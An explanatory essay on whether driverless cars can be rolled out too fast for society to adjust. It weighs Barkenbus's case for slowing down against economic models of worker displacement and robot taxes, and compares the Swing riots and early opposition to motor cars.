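# How fast can self-driving cars be introduced? Public acceptance, political backlash and the time society needs to adjust

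## What is the claim that society can absorb only so much change at once?

A driverless car drives itself within a set area and under set conditions, with nobody at the wheel. Companies in the United States and China sell rides in these cars to the public, and people disagree about how quickly the companies should add more. Some of the disagreement is about safety, but some would remain even if everyone agreed the cars were safe, because it concerns the people who share the road with them and the workers and officials who have to adapt.

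The claim is that a society can absorb only so much change in a given time, and that pushing a technology faster than this provokes a reaction that stops or delays it. If that is right, rushing driverless cars onto the roads could delay their adoption. But if the cars crash less often than human drivers, introducing them slowly also allows injuries that they would have prevented.

Sometimes the claim is that people need time to become familiar with driverless cars. Someone who has driven for thirty years may need many uneventful encounters, over months or years, to get used to seeing an empty driver's seat in the next lane, and perhaps later to riding in a driverless car. A slower introduction isn't necessarily better, because residents of a city with only a handful of these cars rarely encounter one.

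Others have workers and institutions in mind. Gillespie (2016), in *Why It's a Good Thing That Driverless Cars and Trucks Are Going...*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, put the full transition at least 30 years away and welcomed the wait because it would give people time to retrain. He dismissed the fear that 3.5 million American truckers would lose their jobs overnight, noting that manufacturing's share of the US workforce peaked at about 38 percent in 1943 and then visibly fell for decades. He thought major changes of this kind are slow anyway, and did not ask anyone to delay the cars. He recalls that people in Buffalo in the early 1990s behaved as if the factory jobs had vanished in a day, although the city had been in decline since 1950. He uses the example to criticize nostalgia, but it also suggests that even forty years of warning does little to help a city if nobody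 there uses the time to adjust.

Ride-hailing drivers may get much less notice than that. In August 2026 a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta said that robotaxis were already pushing down their pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). Institutions set the pace of change as well as adjusting to it. Waymo, the largest American operator, can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides there within months, but according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), it moves much more slowly where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

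In the political version of the claim, a regulator, a legislature, or a union with allies in either can stop a service that most residents like or never think about, even without mass unemployment. The timing depends on how soon opponents find a grievance and an official willing to act on it, which can happen while there are still few cars. A city's residents might get used to driverless cars within a year and its taxi drivers might need ten years to find other work, but the state legislature might step in during the third month.

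### Barkenbus's case for a slower rollout

Jack Barkenbus, who studies technology and society, states the claim most clearly for cars. In *To get the most out of self-driving cars, tap the brakes* (2018), he urged industry and government to "slow the rollout down to a pace the public can adjust to".

His argument starts from a mismatch between how officials and drivers saw the danger of driving. About 100 people died on American roads every day, which is why officials wanted driverless cars quickly. Most drivers did not feel the danger. A rare airline crash horrified them, but they thought little about the daily road deaths and believed they drove better than average. So the cars' main selling point, safety, addressed a problem that the public did not think it had. People would also have to give up control to a machine, which research by the psychologist Paul Slovic had found to make them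 very uncomfortable.

Barkenbus thought crashes were inevitable in the early years. The public might tolerate them if it had asked for the technology. But if people were sceptical and companies had promised them a near-perfect driver, they would turn against the technology as oversold, a reaction he calls "betrayal aversion". Newspapers would report the gap between the promise and the crashes, and politicians would offer to protect the public. He pointed to nuclear power and genetically modified organisms as cases where this had already happened.

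Barkenbus returned to the argument that summer, after an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In a longer essay, *Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he warned that a backlash could delay the cars by decades and might feed a wider "techlash" against Silicon Valley and artificial intelligence. That last point is the closest he comes to the idea that society has a limited capacity for change, shared between driverless cars and everything else that is new.

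Barkenbus proposed starting with driver assistance, systems that help steer, brake or keep a safe distance while a human remains responsible. He cited forecasts that widespread use of these aids would prevent nearly 10,000 deaths a year in the United States. He also cited an industry survey in which drivers who had at least two of them were more positive about full automation. The survey is weak evidence that the aids changed anyone's mind, because people who choose cars with the latest aids may already have liked automation. Under his proposal, officials would let companies go further only as proof of safety came in. Barkenbus admitted that this would "somewhat delay" the full saving of lives. The delay might be longer than that suggests, since he also reported that at the usual rate of uptake the aids could take another 25 years to reach nearly every car.

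The opposing view is that every year of delay leads to more deaths. A report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded that introducing the cars quickly could save hundreds of thousands of lives, even though the cars would still crash.

Barkenbus gave two reasons for going slowly but did not separate them. He thought the cars were not good enough, and doubted that a computer would ever drive better than an alert human. He also thought the public was not ready. Waymo now says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. If the true figure is anywhere near that, the first reason has lost most of its force for Waymo. The argument then has to be that companies should hold back a safer car because people are not yet used to it, which is much harder to defend.

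He also never said how fast is too fast. He was worried by the rush in 2018, when General Motors was aiming for driverless cars in major cities by 2019 and Ford for commercial fleets by 2021. Both companies have since given up their robotaxi ventures, and the rollout has been slow compared with the plans of 2018.

### What counts as driverless, and who runs the services

SAE International, an engineers' association that sets standards for vehicles, sorts automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human does everything. A Level 1 car has one aid, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. A Level 2 car combines several aids and can steer and brake at the same time. The person at the wheel must still watch the road and is responsible for what the car does, even though the car can look as if it is driving itself. Levels 1 and 2 are called driver assistance. At Level 3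 the car drives, but a human must be ready to take over when it sends an alert. A Level 4 car needs no human in the driving seat, but only in a limited area and under certain conditions. Level 5 has no such limits. The driverless cars now on the road are Level 4.

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Riders enter a destination and accept a fare in an app, and the car picks them up. When a Waymo car meets a situation it can't interpret, it can ask remote staff to suggest a manoeuvre, but the car keeps control of the driving, according to Sacra's *Waymo*, a profile for investors. In California, remote staff gave this kind of help about four times per hundred rides in the third quarter of 2026, as Hubbard (2026) shows in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

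Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its main American rivals are Tesla and Zoox, an Amazon company whose vehicle has no manual controls. In China the main operators are Baidu, whose service is called Apollo Go, and two specialist firms, Pony.ai and WeRide.

In November 2026 Waymo was running in 15 American metropolitan areas, with about 4,000 cars and, by Sacra's count, more than 500,000 trips a week. That is double the 250,000 of April 2025, but InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* shows that the company had already announced 500,000 in March, so growth may have slowed since. It has slowed in California, where Hubbard puts September's weekly rides only about 8 percent above April's peak. The company plans to grow faster than it has recently. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported a target of 20,000 cars by the end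 of 2027, and KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* adds an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Coverage is also growing quickly. In late October Waymo set out to add nearly 250 square miles in five markets within a week, which Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, calculated is roughly the size of Tesla's entire robotaxi area in Houston. Sacra describes the Chinese services only as "large-scale" and gives no ride counts for Tesla or Zoox.

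### Opinion, acceptance and backlash

Arguments about the public's readiness often confuse opinion, acceptance and backlash. Opinion is what people tell a pollster. In 2017 more than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were worried about driverless cars, and after the crashes of early 2018 nearly three quarters told the American Automobile Association that they were afraid. Acceptance is willingness to do or allow a particular thing. A person may refuse to ride in a driverless car but be content to share the road with one, or may object to sharing the road with one but see no reason for the state to withhold a licence. Backlash is organised or official action that restricts the technology in response to it.

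In the autumn of 2026, California restricted Waymo's driverless cars even though ridership was growing and the reported collision rate was falling. Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in the state in September, its busiest month there and 50 percent more than a year earlier. Its reported collisions per mile had fallen to the lowest rate in seven quarters of data. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and called them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market but continued trips on ordinary streets.

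Passengers were judging their trips, while the department was concerned with one recurring fault. The record month also doesn't mean that the average Californian had warmed to the cars, since a keen minority can fill many of them and Waymo had also added cars. Whether the order was a backlash is debatable. It fits the definition, because it was an official restriction made in response to the technology. But a regulator with no opinion about the pace of change could have issued it, so it is weak evidence that Waymo had moved faster than society could bear.

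### What would count for the claim, and what against it

The claim can't be tested if "too fast" just means "fast enough to cause a backlash", because any rollout would then fit it, whether or not a backlash followed. To test it, researchers have to define "too fast" in advance, as a number of cars, miles or places added per year, and then see whether a backlash follows when a rollout exceeds that pace.

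The most convincing support would come from similar cities that introduced the same number of equally safe driverless cars, some within a year and others over five, if only the fast cities then brought in restrictions. Those restrictions would also have to last, because a fast city that halts its service for two months and then resumes is still well ahead of a slow one. The claim would be weaker if opposition were just as strong in places with few or no driverless cars, or if it followed a single bad crash or a loss of earnings regardless of the speed of the rollout.

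The effect of familiarity needs a separate test, ideally repeated surveys of the same people as the cars arrive. A gradual rollout makes sense if acceptance grows with time, but if it grows with the number of times people encounter or ride in the cars, adding cars faster would bring acceptance sooner.

Real rollouts are poor tests of whether speed causes backlash, because companies choose where to go. Waymo launches quickly where the rules are already in place and waits where they are not, so the cities with fast rollouts are probably the more welcoming ones, and a simple comparison would make speed look more harmless than it is. Fleet size can make speed look more harmful than it is. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, counting every contact, however slight. Five times the driving at the same rate would mean about 1,000 collisions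 a quarter. If complaints and restrictions grew along with that number, the cause could be the size of the fleet rather than the speed of the expansion, since a slower rollout to the same size would eventually produce as many collisions a quarter.

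## Why might the speed of a change matter, and not only its direction?

A company could build up the same fleet of 20,000 driverless cars over two years or over twenty. The speed matters in its own right only if a fast introduction causes problems that a slow one would not. Social theorists have suggested several possible problems. Economists have studied one of them, the time displaced workers need to find other work, and built models to quantify it.

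### Polanyi, Ogburn and Toffler

Karl Polanyi, an Austro-Hungarian economic historian, argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that "the rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction". His example was England between the 1490s and the 1640s, when landlords were fencing in open fields and common land, and many turned ploughland into sheep pasture, which needed far fewer workers. Polanyi accepted that enclosure was an improvement in the long run. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and the wool supplied a cloth industry that gave work to many of the people forced off the fields. But villagers could lose their homes well before they found that work, so he thought the outcome depended on whether people could adjust as fast as the change arrived. He also argued that a government that cannot choose the direction of a change may still be able to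 influence its rate.

The Crown fought enclosure for about 150 years, and Polanyi credits it with slowing the process enough for people to bear it. His evidence is thin. He concedes that the laws against enclosure never seem to have obstructed it seriously. Landlords got their own servants onto the juries, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field. Polanyi replies that the laws were meant only to slow enclosure, but he doesn't estimate how fast it would have gone without them, so the delay could have been decades or almost nothing.

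Enclosure is also an awkward test of whether speed matters, because the lords were taking land in which other people had rights. Polanyi himself calls it robbery, and villagers might have been as angry at being robbed over fifty years as over five. Trying to slow a change can also provoke a reaction. Lord Protector Somerset, who governed England for the boy king Edward VI, denounced enclosures. After a peasant revolt, his opponents overthrew and executed him, and they repealed the laws against enclosure.

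In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" for the period after an invention in which laws, customs and organisations have not yet caught up with it. His classic example, according to the reference article *Cultural Lag*, was the car, which could travel much faster than earlier vehicles long before road builders adapted to its speed. He also studied factory accidents. Machines had injured American workers for decades before states made employers pay compensation. He did not think society would ever finish catching up, because he expected new lags to appear as old ones closed, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*.

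Measuring how late a law came requires deciding when it should have changed, which is a matter of opinion. Critics of the idea of cultural lag made this objection early on. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, the idea survived partly because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, concludes that it is neither scientifically nor theoretically sound. Even someone who accepts the idea need not want slower technology, because a legislature that writes its robotaxi rules a year sooner closes the gap as much as a company that waits a year.

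The journalist Alvin Toffler applied the argument to the individual mind rather than to institutions. In 1965 he coined the term "future shock" for the stress and disorientation that come from "too much change in too short a time", as Kirkus Reviews put it when his book *Future Shock* appeared in 1970. In its opening chapter, he predicted that millions of psychologically normal people would suffer an "abrupt collision with the future" before the end of the twentieth century. His is the most literal version of the idea that people have a limited capacity for change, in which a new job, a move to another city and an unfamiliar machine all draw on the same reserve.

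Toffler spent five years visiting people and places affected by change, which produced plenty of anecdotes but no measured limit on how much change people can take. His best data came from medical researchers who scored people on events such as bereavement, divorce or a new job, and found that those with high scores fell ill more often. That evidence concerns personal upheavals, which are much bigger events than passing a car with an empty driver's seat. The mass breakdown he predicted is hard to find in the decades that followed, when people bought computers and mobile phones in enormous numbers. Gioia argues in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* that the exact opposite happened.

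### How normal turnover softens the loss of jobs

The economic argument for a slower pace is easier to check. Each year, people in every trade retire or move to other work, and an employer who doesn't replace them can shrink the workforce without dismissing anyone.

Suppose a country has 100,000 professional drivers, and 8,000 of them leave the trade each year anyway. If driverless cars remove 8,000 posts in the first year, nobody has to be dismissed. If they remove 20,000, then 12,000 drivers lose their jobs. If the same 20,000 posts went over five years, at 4,000 a year, nobody would have to be dismissed, although the country would end up with just as few driving jobs.

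The number of posts that can be removed without dismissals also falls each year. If the 8,000 are 8 percent of the workforce, only 7,360 of the remaining 92,000 drivers will leave in the second year, and removing another 8,000 posts would require dismissing 640 people. At 8 percent a year, it takes a little over eight years to halve the workforce through departures alone.

A rollout that is gradual nationally can still be abrupt in one city, because robotaxi companies expand city by city. Suppose 8,000 drivers leave the job nationally each year, and robotaxis eliminate 8,000 posts in a year. If all those posts are in one city with 10,000 drivers, where only 800 leave each year, 7,200 drivers there would lose their jobs, even though the national loss matches national turnover.

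The calculation also assumes an employer who can stop hiring. Most ride-hailing drivers work for themselves, and new ones can keep signing up even as the work declines. When that happens, drivers aren't dismissed but share fewer fares and earn less, which the Atlanta drivers' union says is already happening.

### What happens when too many people retrain at once

Drivers who lose their jobs need somewhere to go, and a fast change can make that harder for all of them. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, modelled this for automation in general. He assumes that machines eventually take over 35 percent of work tasks whatever happens, and changes only how quickly they do it. Workers whose jobs disappear join a queue for retraining. Since instructors and course places are limited, the number who get through in a year can approach a ceiling, Z, but never exceed it:

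completions per year = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z))

Here U is the number of people in the queue. The figure 1.26 comes from American training records and means that people take about nine and a half months on average to finish a course and find work when the queue is short. If the queue grows until moving everyone at that speed would take twice the available capacity, the formula gives an average of about 22 months. Some people give up before then and leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early.

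Levy Yeyati models a slow transition, in which adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, and a fast one, in which it takes 4.4 years. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 percent in the slow transition to 26 percent in the fast one. He chose the model's settings to make the slow transition match a benchmark of about 8 percent from an American survey of displaced workers, so only the increase is a result of the model.

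The fast path also brings the productivity gains sooner. By his measure of welfare, the fast path is worth taking if the technology eventually raises labour productivity by at least 7.2 percent. Of the two OECD scenarios he uses for comparison, one is below this threshold, at about 4.1 percent, and the other is above it, at about 9.4 percent.

Companies might automate jobs too fast because they may not pay for the losses this causes. In the model, a worker who loses a job at the peak of the slow transition loses the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings, and costs other people a further 1.29 years by lengthening the queue. If the job is lost five years later, the cost to others is 0.46 years, so waiting can be better for society even when it isn't better for the company.

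Adding retraining capacity can shorten the queue too, not only slowing the transition. With half the retraining capacity, 24.4 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force even on the slow path, so in this model doubling the capacity helps about as much as making the transition three times as long.

There are too few professional drivers to fill a national queue of displaced workers on this scale by themselves. America's 3.5 million truckers make up roughly 2 percent of its workforce, and robotaxis do not replace truckers. But drivers might have to share the queue with office workers who lost their jobs to other kinds of automation. If so, how fast robotaxis can spread without harm depends partly on how fast call centres and accounts departments are cutting jobs.

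### Is it ever best to slow automation down?

Other economists have asked whether a government should deliberately slow automation, given that delay also postpones the benefits. In most of their models, the government does this by taxing robots, a term that covers almost any machine that replaces workers.

Some workers are too far into their careers to change. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models people who choose between routine and non-routine work before their first job and can never switch. The government can see what people earn but not which kind of work they do, so it can't send money directly to routine workers. Taxing robots helps them indirectly by supporting their wages. In the model, the best tax is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the one after that. It then drops to zero, because the workers who were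 stuck have retired and a longer-lasting tax would encourage young people to enter a shrinking trade. Rebelo and colleagues point out that the promise to end the tax is hard to keep, because at every later date a new group of workers has already made its choice and the government would be tempted to protect them too. A temporary limit on driverless cars could easily last longer than planned for the same reason.

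Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, assume that workers can change occupation only slowly and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. In their model, companies automate without taking into account that they are cutting workers' incomes just when those workers are shortest of money. Some delay is therefore efficient even if the government doesn't care about inequality. When Beraja and Zorzi fit the model to the American economy, the best policy lengthens the time automation takes to get halfway (its half-life) from 16 years to 22.

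The overall benefit is small, equivalent to a 0.20 percent gain in consumption. Displaced workers gain 0.80 percent, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent. An earlier working paper with the same title (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) put the overall gain at 4 percent. Because the estimate shrank so much between drafts, its direction is probably more reliable than its size. Beraja and Zorzi list autonomous vehicles among the technologies their argument covers, and mention that Nevada has already put an excise tax on them.

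An argument for a robot tax need not be an argument for going slowly. Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, ask what tax would best limit the inequality that machines cause, in a model with no transition period. They arrive at 3.78 to 6.42 percent in that draft, while MIT's *Should we tax robots?* gives 1 to 3.7 percent for the journal version. They also show that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality is still rising. The abstract of their 2018 version describes technological progress as "always welcome".

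*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models the transition to a new technology and compares a temporary tax on the technology with slower improvement in it. A small tax discourages only the uses that were barely worthwhile, so it costs the economy little, and it raises money. Slower improvement also reduces the harm to displaced workers, but the economy loses useful output from the start, so people overall could end up better or worse off. Lehr and Restrepo studied the automation of routine jobs in the United States and the rise of Chinese imports, and found a case for initial taxes of 5 to 10 percent in both. They found no gain from slower technological progress in either.

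A cap on the number of robotaxis would work more like the tax than like slower progress, except that scarcity would raise fares and the extra money would go to the companies holding the permits. A bigger problem with applying any of these results to driverless cars is that the models measure the benefits of automation in output or consumption and leave out deaths prevented. Lehr and Restrepo say their tax has to be added to whatever subsidy a technology deserves on other grounds. If driverless cars protect pedestrians and other drivers, who aren't paying for the ride, the cars may deserve a subsidy larger than the tax.

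### What if the technology turns out to be harmful?

Job losses are only one reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a new technology that may or may not turn out to be a disaster. As time passes without one, people have more reason to think it is safe. A sector of the economy should adopt the technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck with it)

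The symbol μ is how likely the technology currently seems to be the disastrous kind, and λ is how soon disaster would be likely to strike if it is. The third term, η, is the probability that a sector can't go back after adopting the technology. At first μ is high, so few sectors should adopt the technology. The rest should follow as μ falls, slowly at first and then faster. Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that a technology that improves faster may need to be adopted more slowly, because in their model the damage grows with the technology's power.

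This is the most rigorous argument for caution in the group, but two of its assumptions fit driverless cars badly. Much of the argument depends on η, because if η is zero, the right-hand side is also zero and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology produces more than the old one. Driverless cars look fairly easy to withdraw, since the order that Potter reported in November 2026 was enough to take Waymo's cars off California's freeways. Withdrawing them could become harder if a city's human drivers had all found other work, or if most households had sold their cars.

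The other assumption is that society learns about the danger equally fast however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can often recognise a misuse before it becomes widespread. But companies and regulators learn about rare crashes mainly from miles driven, and a small fleet accumulates those miles more slowly. Limiting the number of cars would therefore also delay the evidence needed to justify introducing more.

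Another drawback of waiting for certainty about harm is that an open-ended threat of regulation can reduce invention. Gans (2024) cites medical implants, where patenting fell by 35 percent after the law looked likely to make suppliers liable for more. Lehr and Restrepo found no benefit in this kind of slowdown.

### Why gradual reforms can be easier to start and to keep

In all these models, the government picks the best pace and sticks to it. Real governments need support to begin a reform and more support to stop the next government from undoing it. In the 1990s, the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland, writing about the move from central planning to markets, argued that reforming step by step can help with both.

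They argue that people who don't know whether a reform will help or hurt them are more willing to try one part of it, because a single step is easier to reverse than a complete overhaul. If the first step goes well, the people who gained from it have a reason to want the next one and something to lose by turning back. So it makes sense to begin with the parts that most people will like. For driverless cars, that might mean starting in a district with few taxis and poor buses, under a permit that the city can withdraw.

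The argument for gradual change only works if people learn something from the first step before they decide on the second. A pilot with a dozen cars that hardly anyone sees would get the company a permit without teaching the public anything. Supporters of rapid reform in Eastern Europe also had a good argument against going slowly. They thought reformers had only a short time before their opponents organised, so they wanted to change as much as possible before then.

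Historical evidence does not settle the dispute. In his foreword to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz blames Russia's economic collapse on the speed of its market reforms, which came before the country had the laws and institutions to support them. The economy shrank by almost half, and the share of people in poverty rose from 2 percent to nearly 50. But Poland also freed its prices and trade very quickly, in 1990, and recovered much sooner, so speed can't be the whole explanation for Russia.

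The evidence from Colombia is more precise, although it comes from a model. In 1990 the government began to cut effective tariffs, which fell by 37.5 percent in two years. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that about 3 percent of workers a year were leaving the industries that lost protection, and that about 20 percent would have had to leave each year to justify such a rapid cut. They calculate that the best policy for workers' welfare would have kept a quarter of the original tariffs in place after ten years. But a slower reform might not have survived politically for that long.

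### "AI as Normal Technology" and the limits on adoption

Polanyi thought governments sometimes have to slow a change down. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think society mostly does this without trying. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that a technology can spread into everyday use no faster than people and institutions change. A company that buys a new system still has to reorganise its work around it, and regulators want evidence before they allow it in dangerous settings. So they expect the effects of AI to arrive over decades, however fast laboratories develop it. They don't mean the effects will be small, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, as Second Thoughts' critical commentary *Lab vs. Life* notes. The commentary adds that "decades" would have struck most people as quite fast before ChatGPT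 appeared.

Driverless cars fit this account well. Google started its project in 2009, and seventeen years later Waymo, the company that grew out of it, is still not in most American cities.

The best-known reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that doctors, lawyers and other professionals began using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to decide. Levy Yeyati likewise cites evidence that generative AI has spread through workplaces faster than personal computers did. This objection is strong for software that anyone can open in a browser, but weaker for robotaxis, which need vehicles, depots and usually a permit before they can carry passengers.

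Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, that may not reassure taxi drivers. Their limit applies to the organisations that adopt a technology, while Levy Yeyati's applies to the people whose work it replaces. A robotaxi company may spend ten years preparing to enter a city and then take most of the fares within two years, and the drivers there would feel the change only in those two years.

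### Is there a rate that society can absorb?

Nobody has measured the speed above which a change becomes too fast for society to adjust. Levy Yeyati says that adjustment capacity "is not measured", and his scenarios for it range from 0.44 to 5.25 percent of the workforce a year. Because the highest figure is about twelve times the lowest, the same rollout could be harmless in one scenario and far too fast in another. For non-economic forms of adjustment, such as getting used to an empty driver's seat, Ogburn and Toffler offer nothing that a regulator could convert into a number of cars per year.

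A slow change can also leave people angry for longer. A trade that shrinks over twenty years keeps its union and many of its voters for most of that time, and it may still recruit people who will lose out later. Even if normal turnover prevents dismissals, pay can fall for ten years. Gillespie's example of Buffalo also suggests that a gradual loss may not feel gradual.

The size of a loss may matter more than its speed, because delay seems to make little difference when the loss is severe. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that American workers displaced by competition from Chinese imports lost 9.5 to 12 percent of their welfare. Even if the best possible temporary tax had slowed the change, these workers would still have lost as much as 9 percent. For routine workers displaced by automation, the estimated loss was only 1 to 3 percent, and such a tax would have eliminated it.

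Compensating displaced workers addresses their losses directly. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that paying the average displaced worker about $20,000 would help those workers as much as their optimal slowdown. They see this as an argument for the slowdown, because the payments would total far more than the United States budgets for workers hurt by trade. With driverless cars, compensation could be the better choice because it would not delay the cars. Taking six more years to reach the halfway point would also mean six more years of crashes that the cars might have prevented.

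## Did earlier technologies provoke a backlash because they came too fast?

Historians can't rerun the same wave of automation at a different speed, as an economist can in a model, so they have to compare different technologies. For each one, they can ask how fast it spread, who lost out, how those people resisted, and whether their resistance changed the outcome. If speed itself provokes a backlash, the technologies that spread fastest should have met the strongest resistance, or at least people should have started resisting when the spread sped up.

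### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm labourers used to earn up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain with a flail to loosen it from the husks. In 1786 Andrew Meikle, a Scottish millwright, invented a threshing machine. A worker could thresh about five times as much grain with a horse-driven machine as by hand, and about ten times as much with a water-powered one. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking the machines, and more than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties. These were called the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", a fictional leader named in threatening letters to farmers.

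Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how far threshing machines contributed to the riots. They identified machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from official farm surveys, then compared their locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes without a machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one.

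Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes with different soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay parishes had been about as peaceful as the others before 1830, but they had fewer machines, and in 1830 they had fewer riots. By this method, each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots. That can't be literally true, because the roughly 600 machines in the data would then account for nearly 4,000 riots, more than took place. Most machines were never mentioned in newspaper advertisements. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those appear in the advertisements, so each recorded machine probably represents several.

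The machines caused riots, but it is much less clear that the speed of their introduction did. They spread slowly at first, because they were expensive and unreliable, and faster after 1810. The great wave of riots came in 1830, 20 years after the spread quickened and 44 years after the invention. Caprettini and Voth counted machines but did not measure how recently they had arrived, so a parish that had owned one since 1805 looks the same in their data as a parish that bought one in 1829.

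Caprettini and Voth found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where a labourer could more easily leave for another job. The link was stronger where landlords had enclosed more of the common land. Both comparisons use simple correlations, and the researchers call them suggestive. The year mattered too. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that someone will always throw a match, but "the forest has to be dry". That year the harvest was bad, poor relief was under strain, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium.

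The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. The riots may still have delayed the technology. The abstract of a 2017 working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article does not include this result in its conclusions, so it is tentative.

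### The motor car in Britain

The British Parliament restricted motor vehicles before anyone had built a practical car. The Locomotive Act of 1865, usually called the Red Flag Act, applied to the steam engines that hauled loads along country roads. It limited them to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. In 1878 Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag but still required someone to walk ahead. In 1896 it freed light vehicles from these rules and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour, and motorists celebrated by driving from London to Brighton.

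Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 was not a reaction to rapid change, since there were few steam engines on the roads at the time. The engines frightened horses and damaged road surfaces, and the railways and the coaching trade did not want a new competitor. People often blame the act for Britain's late start in making cars, and it may have contributed. But petrol cars only appeared in the mid-1880s, so the act can have delayed British carmakers by about ten years at most.

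### The fight over American streets

The United States had about 8,000 registered cars in 1900, 8 million by 1920 and 23 million by 1929. Well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic between 1920 and 1929, according to *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007). That was three or four times the toll of the previous decade, in a country with about a third of today's population. About three quarters of the dead in cities were pedestrians. Half of those pedestrians were children under 16, according to *The Modern Moloch*, a 99% Invisible radio documentary for which Norton was interviewed.

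Norton, a historian of technology, argues that cars also violated a shared understanding of what streets were for. In 1910, people walked wherever they liked in the street and children played there. Most people, including many motorists, thought that anyone who drove faster than a horse was responsible for the consequences. But people bought cars for their speed, so this view put motorists in the wrong for using them as intended.

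The law largely favored pedestrians. In 1913 a Chicago judge ruled that the streets "belong to the city, not to the automobilists", and an Illinois judge later struck down a city's rule that people must cross at right angles or on crosswalks. Juries tended to make the car owner pay, no matter who was at fault. In 1906 states typically limited cars to ten miles an hour in cities. Indiana's limit was eight, and by 1919 the state had raised it only to ten. Some women in Kansas City hit police officers with their parasols when the police tried to keep pedestrians out of the roadway.

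Low speed limits were almost impossible to enforce, so opponents of fast driving wanted cars to have governors, devices that would stop a car from exceeding a set speed. In a survey of police chiefs, 318 favoured governors and 161 were against. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance that would have cut every car's engine at 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and their allies paid for a large campaign against it, and a local newspaper reported that voters had rejected it by seven to one.

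This was the closest the opponents came to a real restriction, and Norton thinks it frightened the industry more than anything else. Carmakers, dealers and motor clubs concluded that fighting one ordinance after another wouldn't be enough while the public still blamed cars for the deaths. They would have to persuade people that streets were for vehicles and that pedestrians were responsible for their own safety.

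A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jaywalker" was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa suit shouted the word through a megaphone at careless pedestrians. When the police commissioner used it in 1915 for people who crossed in the middle of a block, the New York Times called it "a truly shocking name". Over the next ten years, safety campaigns, many of them supported by local motor clubs, made the word common. In 1920 San Francisco put pedestrians through mock trials in the street, in front of a crowd. Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids gave jaywalkers cards explaining that cutting corners had been fine when traffic was horse-drawn, but that "conditions have changed!" One Michigan couple received about 15 of the cards for crossing outside the crosswalks.

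The opponents tried "jay driver" in return, but it never caught on. Norton thinks this was partly because nobody with the industry's money promoted it, and partly because "jay" meant a bumpkin, and a man in a powerful new machine didn't look like one, though he might be a tyrant.

Los Angeles turned the campaign into law. A traffic commission led by a Studebaker sales manager hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old Harvard doctoral student, to write a new traffic code. He told the press that the old rule giving everyone equal rights in the roadway "must give way before the requirements of modern transportation". From January 1925, pedestrians downtown had to keep to crosswalks and obey signals, or raise a hand to stop the cars where there were no signals. Pedestrians had largely ignored earlier police rules and the local automobile club's "jay walking" signs, so the club persuaded the city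 to delay enforcement and arranged talks on every local radio station. The police first blew whistles at jaywalkers so that bystanders would laugh at them, and arrests became common only after months of this. Other cities copied the code.

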